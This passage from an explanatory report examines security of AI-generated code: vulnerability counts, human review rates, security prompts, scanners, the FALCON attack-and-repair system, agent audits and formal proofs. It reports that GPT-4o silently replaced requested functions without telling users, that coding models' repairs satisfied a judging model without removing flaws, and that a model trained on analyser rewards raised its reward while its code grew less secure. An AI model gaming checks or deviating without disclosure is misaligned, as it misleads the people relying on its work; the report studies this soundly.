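A vulnerability record dates from when somebody reports the flaw, which may be many years after somebody wrote it, so the increase doesn't mean that programmers or models wrote twice as many flaws. When a model finds a mistake from 2009 in an old program, the mistake counts towards 2026, although the program is no more dangerous than before and will be safer once its users install the repair. AI therefore raises the count by finding old flaws as well as by writing new ones. Separating the two would mean tracing each flaw to the change that introduced it, as the Georgia Tech project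 tries to do.

The 35 CVEs that the project attributed to AI tools in March are well under 1% of the CVEs recorded in an average month of 2026. AI's real share must be far higher, given how much code models now write and how little of it carries a signature. But a low share is also consistent with the age of the software people depend on, much of which is older than coding agents.

The total also misses most of the failures described above, since a flaw in a single company's website, such as Moltbook's, usually gets no CVE record.

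According to VulnCheck, the share of recorded vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. Nearly all of the 100,000 have therefore led to no known attack, so the total greatly overstates the immediate danger. But if the share stays the same, the number exploited rises with the total. At 1.4%, attackers would exploit 700 vulnerabilities from a year with 50,000 and 1,400 from a year with 100,000.

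If AI were mainly finding obscure flaws that attackers would ignore, the exploited share should have fallen. The new flaws may be about as useful to attackers as the old ones were, or attackers may have become faster at using what others publish. The figure is provisional, because attackers have had little time to exploit flaws reported in the autumn and some attacks are never discovered. Defenders still have about twice as many reports to sort through, and they can't know in advance which 1.4% will be exploited.

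## How well human review catches the errors

Teams usually rely on code review to catch flaws before release. Another programmer reads a proposed change and approves it, rejects it or asks for corrections. Reviewers do catch some flaws, but in the clearest experiment most of them missed two planted vulnerabilities unless they were told to look for security problems. With coding agents, the number of changes can also grow faster than the time teams have to review them.

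### What a reviewer sees

A review tool shows the lines the author added or deleted, a few unchanged lines around them, a short description, and usually the results of automatic tests. The reviewer can open the rest of the program, but has to know that it matters and where to look.

Suppose the kitchenware shop's coding agent adds a button that lets customers download an invoice. The reviewer sees this, with plus signs marking the new lines:

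```
+ def download_invoice(invoice_id):
+     invoice = invoices.find(invoice_id)
+     return send_pdf(invoice)
```

Every line does what it appears to do, but none of them checks that the invoice belongs to the customer who asked for it. Maria might be able to download a stranger's invoice by changing the number in the web address. To catch this, the reviewer has to notice that the check is absent. Even then, the reviewer can't tell from these three lines whether the application has the flaw, because code in another file might check each request before it gets this far.

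Clumsy names and leftover debugging lines in human code suggest that the author was in a hurry, so a careful reviewer looks harder. Generated code is usually tidy whether or not it is safe. SRLabs, the security consultancy, calls it "locally plausible". The reviewer can also ask a human author why a check is missing, but somebody who submits an agent's work may not know.

Reviewers also judge code by who wrote it. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code, with randomly assigned labels showing the author's job title and whether the author had used AI. The engineers rated identical code as less secure when the title was junior, but the note about AI use made no detectable difference. Almost all of these engineers generated code with AI themselves,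 so they may have seen nothing unusual in it. Some may also have overlooked the note.

### How often developers check

In Sonar's survey, 48% of developers completely agreed that they always check AI-assisted code before committing it, which means saving it to the project's history. Another 27% somewhat agreed, 11% were neutral and 14% disagreed. ITPro's *So much for 'trust but verify'* reported this in its headline as nearly half of developers not checking generated code. That overstates the result, because a developer who checks almost everything could honestly "somewhat agree" with a statement containing the word "always". But people also tend to exaggerate their diligence, and a "check" could be a quick glance.

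In the same survey, 38% said generated code takes more effort to review than a colleague's code, and 27% said it takes less. In *My Code Is Less Secure with Gen AI*, Kudriavtseva, Hotak and Gadyatskaya (2025) found that 44% of 105 respondents said they spent more time reviewing the security of generated code than of their own, while 20% disagreed. They ran their survey in mid-2024, and about half of the respondents were students, hobbyists or others who didn't consider themselves professional developers.

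In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) conclude that developers who use AI think about security when they review code instead of when they write it. They interviewed 15 professional developers and watched them do security-related tasks with an AI assistant. None mentioned security in their first prompt, even those who had just described the relevant dangers in the interview. The study is small, but if the pattern is common, skipping review is riskier than it used to be.

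Generated code also gets fewer reviews from a person other than its author. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated changes in their GitHub data received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviews on the rest. Human-written changes in the same projects were more likely to get feedback from a person.

The difference was smaller in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for changes with such traces was typically about eight percentage points lower. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate for changes with traces of AI and to 46% for changes without them. Some of the changes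 without traces surely contained unlabelled AI code, and AI reviewers may have made some human comments unnecessary.

### How many flaws reviewers find

The clearest detection rates come from *Less is More* (2022), an experiment that predates coding agents. The researchers asked 150 people, most of them working developers, to review 160 lines of Java that handled user registration for a website. The researchers had planted two vulnerabilities in the code. If a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected passwords with MD5, the outdated function described earlier.

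| Instructions to the reviewer | Found the password in the log | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| None about security | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The same, with 7 items chosen for this code | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Telling reviewers to look for security problems made a very large difference, and giving them checklists as well added little or nothing. Reviewers who were not told to do this often said they had focused on other things, such as the structure of the code, or lacked the necessary knowledge. The one person who found the password in the log worked at a bank that warns its staff about logging passwords.

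These rates may not match those in a working team. Of the 522 people who opened the experiment, 357 never finished it, and those who did were probably more diligent than average. The participants had also never seen the program before, while a team's reviewers know their own code. An instruction given just before a single review may also work better than one a reviewer has read every day for a year. Even so, more than half of the people who were looking for security problems missed a password in a log.

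*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) found that AI help didn't raise developers' detection rate. In the experiment, 29 developers reviewed small programs containing 48 planted problems in total. They worked either alone, with a review written by GPT-4, or with a review they believed was machine-written that listed every planted problem.

Reviewers found a median of 50% of the planted problems, whether they worked alone or with GPT-4's review. GPT-4 had already listed 42% on average, so reviewers who had its review added very little. They mostly commented on the lines it had pointed out. Reviewers given a complete list of the problems kept nearly all of it but saved no time, because they still had to check each comment against the code.

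Most of the planted problems made the code harder to maintain rather than less secure, and current models would probably find more of them than GPT-4 did. The effect on reviewers' attention seems more likely to persist as models improve. If a model's review misses a flaw, the person reading it may miss the flaw too. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the machine's comments only after they have written their own. SRLabs follows a similar order in its audits, starting by hand and using AI later to check for gaps.

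Experiments from 2026 measured how people review code more than how many flaws they find. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. Participants looked longer at code labelled as AI-generated, up to 60% longer for the more complex pieces, but their eye movements showed no sign of a more thorough inspection. The researchers had planted faults in the code but deliberately did not score who found them.

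*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) comes closer to measuring detection. Its 385 participants had to accept or reject a suggested code correction. They accepted wrong corrections more often when the code was complex. Whether the label credited a person or an AI made no clear difference.

Butler and colleagues planted two to four bugs in three of their four pieces of code, but they measured ratings and the number of comments, not whether the engineers found the bugs. Some engineers left no comment even on the buggy code. Partway through the study, the researchers began requiring at least one comment.

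Evidence from real projects supports the same conclusion but is less precise. According to *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), reviewers of agents' security patches in open-source projects often accept patches with recurring weaknesses, such as injection flaws, while rejecting others for minor problems. This may be because minor problems are often visible in the changed lines, while recognizing an injection flaw can require knowing where the data came from.

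### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happens to review when output grows. It examines a mid-sized software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of changes accepted into the company's software. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes between January 2024 and April 2026.

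Proposed changes per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. AI may not have caused all of the increase. The researchers compared developers' output before and after they started using AI, adjusted for changes that affected everyone, and estimated a gain of roughly 1.5 times. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

Total output rose even more, to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore faced about twice as many changes.

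| Share of proposed changes | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 changes the company used to make, it now made about 310. At these rates, the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. Reviewers may have read some of these changes and found nothing to comment on, but it seems unlikely that so many more changes suddenly needed no comment. Generated changes also took about 20% longer to get from their first human review to acceptance than comparable changes by the same developer, without going through more rounds of correction. He and colleagues interpret this as a shortage of reviewers' time.

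Despite this, the share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow a generated change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence that quality did not collapse, because if half the new code had been broken, developers would have had to remove or repair it.

The share of changes that are reversed is weak evidence about security, because a team reverses a change only after noticing something wrong with it. The shop would quickly reverse a change that broke the checkout, but the invoice button works for every honest customer, so its flaw could go unnoticed. If the shop did find the flaw, it would probably add the missing check and keep the button, which would not count as a reversal. He and colleagues acknowledge that reversals miss many defects and that their share can fall simply because the total number of changes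 grows. The company also gave its developers AI tools without spending limits, so a firm with a tighter budget might have gained less output and put less strain on its reviewers.

### When output doubles and review time does not

The kitchenware shop faces the same problem on a smaller scale. With the agent, its output doubled from 100 changes a month to 200, and its new vulnerabilities doubled from two to four. Suppose the shop had 50 hours a month for review both before and after adopting the agent, which used to allow 30 minutes per change, and that a 30-minute review catches half of the vulnerabilities.

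If every change still gets 30 minutes, the reviewers finish 100 a month and the backlog grows by another 100. After six months, 600 changes are waiting, and a new one will wait about six months for review. The shop also releases no more than it did before it had the agent.

It could instead cut each review to 15 minutes, or fully review the riskiest-looking half of the changes and release the rest unread. The table is based on two assumptions: a 15-minute review catches 30% of vulnerabilities, and the riskier-looking half contains three of the four vulnerabilities.

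| | Before the agent | Full reviews for all | Short reviews for all | Full reviews for the riskier half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes released per month | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Changes waiting after six months | 0 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Vulnerabilities caught per month | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Vulnerabilities released per month | 1 | 1 | 2.8 | 2.5 |

The catch rates are invented, but hurried reviewers probably do miss more errors. In *Less is More*, people who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the password in the log, though time had no clear effect on whether they found the use of MD5. The shop's changes are also twice as long as before, so cutting the review to 15 minutes leaves nine seconds per line instead of 36.

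With either faster option, the shop releases more than twice as many vulnerabilities as before, even though the agent's changes are no more likely to be vulnerable than the developers' own. If faster output also weakens review, the problem is worse than Wysopal's argument about speed implies. The company that He and colleagues studied mixed these options. It had more silent approvals and more changes that no person reviewed, and changes waited longer for careful review.

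### Making review time go further

Telling reviewers to look for security problems takes almost no effort and has the best experimental support of any remedy here. A team could put the instruction in the review tool and show it only for changes that touch logins, payments or customer data, so that reviewers keep noticing it.

Smaller changes should help too, since reviewers generally do better with less to read, and the experiment on complexity suggests that they accept more mistakes in complicated code. Agents make it harder to keep changes small because they can produce a large change as easily as a small one. But splitting a change can hide errors in how its parts fit together. If the invoice button is submitted on Monday and the code that checks customers' identities on Thursday, neither reviewer may notice that nothing connects them.

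Ranking changes by risk helps only if the ranking is good. In the shop's example, fully reviewing a randomly chosen half of the changes would let three vulnerabilities through each month, slightly more than briefly reviewing all of them. A ranking could miss the flaw in the invoice button, because three lines that add a minor feature look harmless. Ranking changes by what the code can reach, such as other customers' records, would be safer than ranking them by length. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review and keep track of the code that people no longer read. They did not test whether this reduces flaws.

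The case for named owners also rests more on opinion than on measured results. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, found that most initially trusted AI-written changes less, and that reviewers wanted credible evidence that the code works and a clearly accountable person. Naming an owner won't by itself reveal a missing check, but it helps if the owner understands the change well enough to answer the reviewer's questions. SRLabs similarly demands a reviewer who can explain the change.

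A written statement of what the change should do can answer some of those questions in advance. Reviewers at a Swedish company described missing context as one of their main difficulties in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025). In Khojah and colleagues' experiment, 14 of the 32 participants used the prompt attached to the labelled code, either to check the code against it or to understand what the code was for. A prompt asking for a download button would have helped with the invoices only if it also gave the reviewer a rule to look for in those three lines, such as "customers may download only their own".

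## What security instructions, tests, scanners and proofs achieve

Human review leaves many flaws for other methods to catch. A team can tell the model to write secure code, test and scan the code, or have a second model attack or audit it. The team can also try to prove that the code has certain properties. Instructions help in some cases but not others, and a leading scanner missed most of the flaws in several short tests. Attacking the running code and sending the failures back for repair works better, but on tasks built from past vulnerabilities it still leaves most working features insecure. Proof gives the strongest guarantee, but only for properties that someone has specified.

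### Asking for secure code

The easiest remedy is to add a security instruction to the prompt. Blain and Noiseux tried this on five older models, using 50 prompts from an earlier version of their test. They told the models to follow best practices, guard against integer overflow and write production-ready code. The share of vulnerable programs fell from 64.8% to 60.8%, a drop of ten programs out of 250. Mistral Large wrote six fewer vulnerable programs, and Llama 3.3 wrote one more. Flaws in memory allocation hardly changed, although many of them came from integer overflow, which the models had been told to guard against.

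*Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces* (Urmi, Pourleyli and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and a small Llama model on 424 Python tasks likely to elicit insecure code. The prompts ranged from plain formatting rules to a warning about malicious users. With the warning, scanners found at least one weakness in 72.0% of GPT-4o's programs, compared with 76.3% under the formatting rules alone. The severity of the findings changed more than this share did.

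| Severity of findings in GPT-4o's code | Formatting rules only | Warning about malicious users |
|---|---|---|
| High | 20.8% | 13.6% |
| Medium | 47.1% | 43.0% |
| Low | 32.0% | 43.5% |

Urmi and colleagues' conclusion that security prompts mostly redistribute risk somewhat understates their result. A program that loses a serious flaw but keeps a minor one is safer, even though it still counts as flawed. The percentages are also shares of all findings, so the low-severity share would have risen to about 35% if some serious findings had disappeared and nothing else had changed. But the Llama model's findings didn't become less severe, so a team can't assume that a prompt that helps one model will help another.

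Security prompts also made GPT-4o depart from its instructions more often. In a sample of 15 tasks, it replaced or removed an explicitly requested dangerous function in three cases under the formatting rules, and in nine or ten with security guidance. For example, it avoided Python's `eval`, which runs any text as code. GPT-4o made these changes without telling the user. Most developers would be better off with the substitute, but they would want to know about it.

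*Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the same collection of tasks, CyberNative, and counted such substitutions as successes. A plain security instruction had a far larger effect in this test. Six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote safe code in 21.8% of cases without the instruction and 84.3% with it.

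These models were newer than those in the other two studies, which probably explains part of the difference. The tasks may explain much of the rest. One task requires the model to copy a long text into a small space with `strcpy`, a C function that doesn't check whether the text fits. A model that follows the prompt exactly fails this task, and a security instruction can lead it to deviate. An ordinary request for a search page doesn't require anything unsafe, so the instruction would have less to correct.

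Xu and colleagues raised the share of safe answers further, to 95.4%, with a method called BRACE that warns the model about specific risks:

1. A language model reads the task and lists the CWE numbers of the flaws most likely to occur.
2. An ordinary program discards numbers that aren't in the catalogue and looks up the official descriptions and remedies for the others.
3. The program adds this text to the task, and the coding model writes the code.

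For the kitchenware shop's search page, the first model should output CWE-89 (SQL injection). The coding model would then receive advice on preventing it before generating the query.

The warnings have to be relevant. On four smaller open models, 91.2% of answers were safe with BRACE, but only 44.2% were safe when the warnings covered randomly chosen flaws. A small language model that Xu's team had trained for the purpose judged these answers by reading them. The gains were smaller on CWEval, which has 119 short tasks and tests that run the code. Six open models had ten attempts at each task. At least one attempt both worked and was secure in 49.7% of tasks without a security instruction, 61.9% with a plain one and 69.6% with BRACE.

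Hints achieve less in large projects. Zhao and colleagues tested them on SusVibes with Claude Sonnet 4, using an ordinary prompt that already included a general security reminder as the baseline. With that prompt, the agent produced 22 features out of 186 that both worked and were secure. When they told it which kind of flaw to avoid, it produced 28. When it had to pick the likely flaws from a list, it produced 27, but 13 fewer features worked overall. It picked seven kinds of flaw per task on average and still missed the relevant one at least a third of the time.

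Some of the agent's new code was safer, but some previously secure solutions stopped working. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the agent concentrated on security and neglected other requirements. A hint to watch for access-control flaws also doesn't specify which customers may see which records.

### Tests of what must not happen

The shop's agent would normally test the invoice button like this:

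```
def test_customer_can_download_invoice():
    log_in("maria")
    response = get("/invoices/1001")    # Maria's own invoice
    assert response.status == 200       # 200 means success
```

The test passes and runs every line of the download function, so a test coverage report would show 100%. But Maria can still change 1001 to 1002 and read Tom's name, address and purchases. More tests in which other customers download their own invoices would pass too.

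A security test checks that something forbidden fails:

```
def test_customer_cannot_download_someone_elses_invoice():
    log_in("maria")
    response = get("/invoices/1002")    # Tom's invoice
    assert response.status == 404       # 404 means not found
```

This test fails until somebody adds the missing ownership check, and fails again if a later change removes it. It takes a minute to write, but only for someone who has thought of the attack and knows the rule. An agent that writes both the code and the tests may not think of the attack or know the rule. Le and colleagues point to evidence that models writing the expected results for tests can record what the code does instead of what it should do. Here the agent might see that the function returns any invoice and write a test that expects it to.

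Fuzzing reduces the need to think of each attack. A fuzzer runs a program on a very large number of inputs, many of them slightly altered copies of earlier ones, and checks for crashes. It works especially well on code that reads complicated files, such as the library that resizes the shop's product photos. Developers often combine it with the sanitizers described earlier, which make the program crash on memory errors that would otherwise go unnoticed.

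A fuzzer would probably never detect the invoice flaw, because sending Maria the wrong invoice doesn't crash anything. It can also miss a crash if the faulty code rarely runs, as Livshits warns about automated checkers in general. Examples include error handling and flaws that appear only under heavy load.

### What scanners catch and miss

Many static analysers look for a path along which untrusted data reaches a dangerous operation. The shop's search page contains a short one:

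```
term = request.args["q"]
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE item = '" + term + "'"
database.execute(query)
```

The scanner has a rule that anything in `request.args` comes from a visitor, so it marks `term` as untrusted. It then marks `query`, which contains `term`, and raises a warning when `query` reaches the database. If the text had first passed through a cleaning function that the rules list as safe, the scanner would have removed the mark.

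This design leads to both kinds of error. If the shop's programmers wrote their own cleaning function, the scanner may not recognise it and will raise a false alarm. If the text passes through a library that the rules don't cover, the scanner can stop tracking it and miss the flaw. Such a scanner has little basis for flagging the invoice function, because reading an invoice is a normal operation and the scanner has no rule about who owns the invoice.

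Two studies measured these errors on short pieces of code labelled as vulnerable or safe. Le and colleagues used programs that models had written for CWEval. Xu and colleagues used CyberNative's paired answers, 400 safe and 400 unsafe. Both studies tested GitHub's CodeQL scanner and had language models read the code. ICD is another scanner.

| Checker | Test set | Vulnerable code flagged | Safe code flagged |
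|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | CWEval | 34% | 18% |
| CodeQL | CyberNative | 38% | 37% |
| ICD | CyberNative | 70% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | CWEval | 72% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | CyberNative | 91% | 76% |

On CyberNative, CodeQL flagged safe and vulnerable code about equally often, so its warnings barely helped distinguish the two. These tests put scanners at a disadvantage, though, because a short function often doesn't show where its data comes from, and some scanners can't detect a flaw without seeing an untrusted source. Some of the code labelled safe may also have had a different, real flaw.

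False alarms matter more in everyday work, where most changes are safe. Suppose four of the shop's 200 monthly changes are vulnerable, and the scanner performs as CodeQL did on CWEval. It would catch one or two of the four and flag about 35 of the 196 safe changes, so only about one warning in 27 would be correct. The rate of false alarms should be lower in practice, since many changes don't involve a database or a password. But a developer who has dismissed 20 warnings in a row is likely to dismiss the next one too.

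Blain and Noiseux report the highest miss rate. Their tool, COBALT, had found an input that breaks the arithmetic in each of 90 programs. They ran six common scanners on these programs, though some could read only part of the set. The scanners missed 88 of the 90 and flagged the other two because of an unrelated unsafe function in the same code. CodeQL checked all 90 and found nothing.

The 98% miss rate applies to a narrow class of flaws. Blain and Noiseux attribute the misses mainly to integer overflow in calculations of memory size, which a scanner can't detect by tracking data flow alone. They chose the 90 programs because COBALT had flagged them, so the comparison couldn't reveal flaws that COBALT misses. Still, it shows that a clean scan is poor evidence that the arithmetic in C code is safe.

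Scanners also miss flaws that depend on what a program is for. Urmi and colleagues read some of the programs that neither of their scanners had flagged. They found password checks whose timing could help an attacker, and an interactive console that let users run any Python code without calling the functions scanners usually look for.

### Attacking the code and repairing it

In October 2026, Le and colleagues described FALCON, a system that attacks a coding agent's work and tells the agent exactly what went wrong. Suppose the shop's agent adds a page where customers download product manuals by file name. FALCON would check it as follows:

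1. It lists the functions that the agent changed.
2. A language model writes short attack scripts for each function. One script might place a secret file outside the manuals folder and then request `../secret.txt`, in which the two dots mean "the folder above".
3. A filter rejects scripts that would prove nothing, such as one that opens the secret file itself. It rejected 11% of the scripts on SusVibes.
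4. FALCON runs the remaining scripts in isolation and records what the code returned and did.
5. Fixed rules search the record for a crash or for signs of a successful attack, such as the secret text in the reply. A language model judges only the records that the rules can't settle.
6. If an attack succeeded, the agent receives the script, the record and the reason, and repairs its code. The cycle can run five times.

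The attacking model never has to predict the correct result, which model-written tests often get wrong. The judging model's task is also easier, because it's simpler to tell whether a request returned the secret file than whether any request could ever return a file it shouldn't. GPT-5.2 was right 88% of the time when it judged records of what the code did, compared with 61% when it judged the source code. FALCON's fixed rules, including crash detection, were right 97.5% of the time without a model.

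Le and colleagues compared FALCON with three other kinds of feedback on CWEval. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the code, with five rounds of each kind of feedback. Hidden tests then measured the share of programs that both worked and were secure.

| Feedback to the coding model | Improvement by the method's own measure | Improvement on the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 points | +25.2 points |
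| CodeQL warnings | +5.0 points | +6.7 points |
| A model's reading of the code | +16.0 points | 0 |
| Model-written tests with expected results | +11.8 points | −1.7 points |

With FALCON, the joint pass rate on the hidden tests rose from 61.3% to 86.6%. The last two rows show a risk of having one model check another. The judge approved more programs after each round of repairs, but the programs were no better, because the coding model's repairs satisfied the judge without removing the flaws.

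FALCON helped much less on SusVibes, where agents work in large projects. GPT-5.4's joint pass rate rose from 20.3% to 25.3%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 20.8% to 24.9%. Slightly more features worked, so the added security didn't break other things. But even with FALCON, only about 36% of GPT-5.4's working features were secure. FALCON finds a flaw only if the attacking model generates the right attack and either a suitable rule exists or the judging model detects the violation. If an attack script logged in as Maria and downloaded Tom's invoice, the record would show an ordinary invoice, and a judging model without information about who owned it might miss the violation.

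The same feedback can improve a model during training. Le and colleagues trained two small coding models with different rewards for secure code. The larger model reached a joint pass rate of 68.7% on CWEval when trained with a reward from FALCON, compared with 57.1% when the reward came from a static analyser. When the smaller model was trained with the analyser's reward, the reward kept rising while the code's real security eventually got worse. Wysopal hopes that AI companies will train models for security, but the results will depend on what they reward. A company that trained only on scanner results could end up with a model that avoids warnings but still writes insecure code.

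### Better methods or just more attempts

Repair loops use several model calls where an ordinary request uses one, and extra calls improve results even without repair. A team could spend the same money on, for example, five independent answers and keep the best one, a method called best-of-n sampling. Kadam reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve generated code and found that few had compared their method with best-of-n sampling at the same cost.

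He then tested 66 of the techniques himself on Gemma 4 31B, a mid-sized open model. Each was meant to make code more readable, faster or more secure. 51 of them improved their intended quality compared with a single answer, but only one beat best-of-n by more than the statistical uncertainty, and 22 did worse than best-of-n. Even if none were really better than best-of-n, one or two of the 66 should appear to win by chance.

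Kadam also tested ten techniques on four models with equal numbers of calls. Repairing code in response to a static analyser's warnings beat best-of-n only on the number of warnings from that analyser, and a language model judge rated the repaired code lower. In general, security techniques reduced scanner findings far more often than they increased the share of code that both worked and was secure. This fits Le's results for the weaker kinds of feedback. Many published gains attributed to prompts, planning and self-correction therefore probably come from extra computation or from changes that only reduce scanner warnings.

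The evidence for FALCON is stronger. All four kinds of feedback had five rounds, so extra rounds alone can't explain why only FALCON gained 25 points. The SusVibes comparison is weaker because the agents without FALCON had no additional repair rounds. BRACE's smaller gain on CWEval is also fairly credible, because BRACE adds little computation and every method had ten attempts per task. The tests of FALCON and BRACE are both less strict than Kadam's, and best-of-n sampling could close some of the gap in both.

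Kadam's results come mostly from one model and short tasks, and a technique that fails to beat best-of-n may still be useful. Best-of-n also needs a way to choose the best answer, which Kadam did partly with a static analyser. Using a more capable model may be another simple option, since the more capable of the thirteen current models he tested tended to write more secure code.

### Models as auditors

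Models recognise many of their own mistakes when asked. Blain and Noiseux showed five models 89 of their own programs in which the solver had found a flaw, and the models identified 70 as vulnerable. Mistral Large identified all 17 of its flawed programs, and GPT-4o identified 12 of its 18. Blain and Noiseux conclude that the models have the necessary knowledge but don't apply it when writing code.

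That is plausible, and Sun's team found a similar recognition rate with newer models. But all 89 programs were flawed, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%. On CyberNative, GPT-5.5 flagged 91% of the unsafe answers but also 76% of the safe ones. A developer who asks a chatbot "Is this code secure?" will often get a list of problems even if the code is secure.

Agents do much better when they can explore a whole project, run it and repair what they find. In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) created 250 tasks by planting new vulnerabilities in real open-source projects. They told the agent what the software does and which attackers to guard against, but not what the flaw was, where it was or how many places it affected. The agent had an hour and no internet access. A repair counted only if it blocked a set of hidden attacks and the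 software still passed its functional tests.

| Agent's model | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in four | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | $1.85 |
| Muse Wonder | 66.1% | 78.8% | $2.73 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.0% | 77.2% | $3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | $3.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | $0.04 |

At these prices, the shop could audit its code after each of its 200 monthly changes for about $370 with Claude Opus 5.5, or $8 with DeepSeek. Auditing a codebase larger than the benchmark's would cost more, but price is no longer a good reason to skip an audit. Different agents also catch different flaws. Together, the top three solved 226 of the 250 tasks, while the best one alone solved 198.

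The percentages in the second column are harder to achieve in practice. The researchers used hidden attacks to find out which of the four attempts had succeeded, but the shop would have four different patches and no such test. Every project in the benchmark also contained a flaw, so the results don't show how often an agent makes unnecessary repairs to safe code.

The hidden attacks matter because a patch can easily stop one attack and leave the flaw in place. If a file server has five functions that build a file path from a visitor's text, and an agent repairs only the one in the bug report, an attacker can still exploit any of the other four. The researchers added attack variants to catch such partial repairs. The agents' weakest areas again involved rules about who may do what. Even the best agents solved only about 60% of the tasks on logins and sessions, and slightly fewer of those on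 trust between parts of a system, compared with almost 80% on cryptography.

These results are stronger evidence than any of the scanner results that machines can do much of the checking. They don't show that agents catch their own mistakes, since the researchers planted these flaws in human-written projects. If an agent wrongly assumes while coding that any customer may read any invoice, it could make the same assumption in its audit. A written description of the rules, like the description of likely attackers that Gonzalez-Pumariega's team provided, would help with both writing the code and auditing it.

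### Proving that code is safe

A test checks one input at a time, while a proof can cover all possible inputs. Even at a length of ten bytes, there are about 1.2 × 10²⁴ possible inputs, and a fuzzer that tried a million per second would need roughly 38 billion years to run them all.

Proofs also suit language models unusually well. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) points out that it doesn't matter if a model hallucinates while writing a proof, because a small, trusted program called a proof checker rejects any proof with an invalid step, and the model has to try again. Nobody has to read the proof to trust it. Kleppmann would rather have a model prove its code correct than have people review it, and he predicts that AI will bring formal verification into the mainstream.

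Formal verification used to take too much work to be practical. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) puts the proofs at 180 million lines, more than any team of people could have written or read.

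The project started from existing fuzz tests for libraries in OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for fuzzing open-source software. Each fuzz test is a small program that passes arbitrary data to some part of a library. It implies a property worth proving, that no input should make the library crash, so people didn't have to invent a specification for each library. Claude proved such properties for 239 of these test programs. In some cases it first had to fix a bug in the library that the proof attempt had exposed. Some of these bugs had gone undetected for years.

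EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the limits of these proofs. They show that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for inputs under 64 MB. They cover only what the test programs run, so a function that no test program calls could still be unsafe. They also apply to code compiled for RISC-V processors and run on a mathematical model of the processor and Linux. Most servers use other processors, for which the compiler produces different instructions. Any mistake in the model would also weaken the guarantee.

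Within those limits, the proofs rule out memory errors for every permitted input, while fuzzers and sanitizers can detect them only on the inputs that are run. If the shop's photo library were among the 123, the proofs would give much stronger assurance about the covered functions than any amount of testing could.

But a proof that the code never crashes wouldn't catch the flaw in the invoice button, which doesn't cause a crash. Someone would have to state the required property, such as "For every customer and every invoice, the download succeeds only if the invoice belongs to the customer." A prover could then show that the agent's code violates it. Stating the property is about as hard as writing the missing security test, but a proof would cover every customer and invoice, not just Maria and Tom.

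Astrogator, the system that compares generated code with a statement of the user's intent, verified 83% of correct programs and identified 92% of incorrect ones in an evaluation Livshits describes. The results are good, but a developer still has to sort out the remaining cases, which Livshits considers the weak point.

The same approach can check some live answers. ARC, another system that Livshits describes, translates a written policy into logic and tests whether a statement follows from it. Its developers report that it almost never approves a statement that doesn't follow from the policy. If the policy is translated correctly, the shop could use such a system to stop the assistant from promising sixty days for returns when the policy allows fourteen.

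### From finding a flaw to fixing it

Reporting a flaw does not make it less harmful, and many poor reports can delay the repair of real flaws. NYU's *Claude Code Security Shows Promise, Not Perfection* quotes Justin Cappos, a professor who helped develop the format of a US government contest for AI security tools. Cappos says the tools did better than expected at finding and patching complex vulnerabilities, but that many AI-generated bug reports amount to "a lot of junk". Maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to read the junk to find the real flaws.

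The CWE-bench results show that writing the repair is becoming the easier part. But the other steps SRLabs listed, such as releasing the repair and getting users to install it, still take time. Until users install it, an attacker who finds the same flaw, or learns of it from the patch, can exploit it.

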